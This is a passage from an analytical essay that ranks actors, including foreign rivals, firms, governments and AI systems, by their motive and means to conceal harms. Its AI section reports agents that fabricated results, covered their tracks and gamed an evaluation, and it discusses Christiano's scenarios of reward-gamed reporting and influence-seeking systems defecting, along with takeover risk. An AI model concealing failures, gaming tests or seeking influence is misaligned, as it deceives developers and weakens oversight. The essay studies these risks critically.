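The Soviet Union tried to misdirect blame for AIDS toward the United States. In 1983 an Indian newspaper with Soviet links printed an anonymous letter claiming that the Pentagon had created the disease, and from 1985 Soviet media spread the story around the world. Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn later found that Black American men who held conspiracy beliefs about HIV used condoms less consistently. Those beliefs also had other sources, including real abuses by American doctors, so nobody can say how many infections the Soviet story caused.

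The campaign also shows why a rival might stop. AIDS reached the Soviet Union, which wanted American help with research, and the United States made clear that it would not cooperate while the accusations continued. Moscow largely dropped the story in 1987. An infection or a financial crisis can easily spread to the country that prolonged it. A rival would have less to lose by prolonging the contamination of wells in one American county, because the harm would stay local, but it would also have little to gain.

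AI makes it cheaper for foreign governments to set up false fronts, and it may also give them chatbots slanted in their favor. Fortune (August 2026) noted that the evidence of slant in American models does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. But Margaret Roberts, who worked on the study of state media in training data, said in a UC San Diego statement that the study's findings suggest language models give powerful actors new incentives to think strategically about the text they publish. A government that wants people to believe its account of an accident has more reason to publish it widely if chatbots will repeat it.

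### People who would rather not know

Concealing a harm is easier when the people close to it have reasons not to investigate it. A household near a plant's leaking tank may not want its well tested, because a bad result would make the house impossible to sell. A worker at the plant may not want to learn that their job depends on poisoning the neighbours.

Huntington's disease is incurable and fatal, and each child of a parent who has it has an even chance of inheriting it. A cheap and accurate genetic test exists, but Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that few people at risk take it before they have symptoms, and that those who go untested tend to plan their lives as if they were healthy.

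People also avoid learning how their actions affect others. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, pooled experiments with 6,531 participants. About 40 per cent declined easily available information about how their decisions affected someone else. The share who behaved generously was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants had to ask for the information than when they were shown it. The stakes were usually a few dollars, and residents whose own children drink the water would surely be more likely to seek information.

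This kind of reluctance makes it easier for others to conceal things, though it rarely hides anything by itself. An assistant that tells people what they want to hear would make them more comfortable staying reluctant. Their reluctance can also end suddenly, for example when a neighbour's child falls ill.

### AI systems with goals of their own

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could come to hide harm without anyone asking it to. Developers train systems by trial and error to score well on things they can measure. It is easier to measure reported crime than actual crime, and easier to measure whether people feel informed than whether they are. At first, people would notice the gap between the measurements and reality and improve the measurements. Christiano argued that this would become harder as the systems became more capable and the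 world more complicated, until the reports looked excellent but were no longer very informative.

Christiano's second scenario is more sudden. Training might produce some systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well. They would behave properly as long as that served them, but might all stop at once during a crisis such as a war, when people would be least able to recover.

There is now evidence for the early steps of the first scenario. METR's 44 incidents include agents that fabricated results and covered their tracks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past an evaluation, in effect to pass without doing the work. According to Forbes Australia, Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and cited this kind of gaming as the reason for concern, because training rewards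 high scores more than real help.

A model that hides a failed test has a motive only in a weak sense, and the concealment usually ends with the task. There is no public evidence of an AI system hiding a harm for months for its own purposes. But even brief concealment matters for accountability, because the model misleads its developer first. If a chemical firm used agents to monitor its tanks and rewarded them for clean reports, the agents could learn to hide leaks, and the firm could sincerely tell the health authority that nothing was leaking.

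### Gains that need no conspiracy

Some people would gain from weak accountability without doing anything to weaken it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes this argument about political power in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. She describes a spectrum of ways AI could damage public understanding. At the "strategic" end, powerful people deliberately confuse and distract everyone else. At the "systemic" end, the public becomes confused without anyone intending it, because technology changes too fast for people to follow and companies have stronger reasons to build AI for research or war than AI that helps the public make sense of events.

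Hadshar expects unequal access to AI to let governments and rich companies understand events much better than everyone else. A chemical firm with that advantage would not need to lie to delay accountability. It could know within a day what was in local wells, while the county was still applying for money to find out.

Hadshar's interviewer objects that almost nobody wants power to become so concentrated, not even most of the people who are powerful now, and asks why they would not stop it. Hadshar answers that change may be too fast for institutions that evolved to work at human speed, and that people cannot coordinate against something they don't understand. She imagines an America that still holds elections, but where voters choose whoever offers the best handouts while a small group quietly decides foreign policy and investment. She also thinks that journalists and judges may matter more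 as a check than the public, so it matters whose AI they use to read the news in ten or twenty years.

She concedes that this is speculative and that AI might improve public understanding. Her account still helps assign motives because it distinguishes between those who benefit from confusion and those who cause it. For example, a company can sincerely deny having misled anyone and still lobby against a public laboratory that would have told people what the company knows.

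### Ranking the actors

The table ranks the seven actors by motive and by means, with 1 as the strongest. Motive is how much an actor typically stands to gain from delay or misdirection, after accounting for its reasons against them. Means include money, legal powers, control of information and access to capable AI.

| Actor | Motive | Means | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms whose products do hidden harm | 1 | 4 | Lawsuits, leaks, rivals |
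| Authoritarian rulers and their officials | 2 | 1 | Rulers need true information |
| Elected leaders | 3 | 3 | Courts, party, reputation |
| AI developers | 4 | 2 | They sell trust, and outsiders test their models |
| Foreign rivals | 5 | 5 | Harm that crosses borders, retaliation |
| AI systems | 6 | 6 | No known lasting purpose of their own |
| People who would rather not know | 7 | 7 | They are often the victims |

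Authoritarian governments are the greatest concern, since no other actor is near the top on both counts. I am fairly confident in that ranking because it rests on well-documented cases and on the fact that such governments can punish the people who would expose them. Firms, elected leaders and developers follow, but their order could easily change. I put developers below other firms on motive because they have disclosed so much, but most of that disclosure came while they were under scrutiny and competing to look responsible. If a developer discovered a slow harm in its best-selling product, and no outside party like Hugging Face announced it first, the developer might behave like any other firm.

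The ranks also describe typical members of each group, and members of the same group vary widely. A mayor in a final term whose city's reservoir has been poisoned has a stronger motive to delay or misdirect accountability than most dictators usually do. Actors from different rows can also work together. For example, a government might keep a developer's test results secret, which spares both of them awkward questions.

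The ranking of AI systems is the least certain. They rank low because the concealment seen so far has been brief and tied to a task. But their means to delay or misdirect accountability are growing faster than anyone else's, and METR's 44 incidents would not include a system that hid something well.
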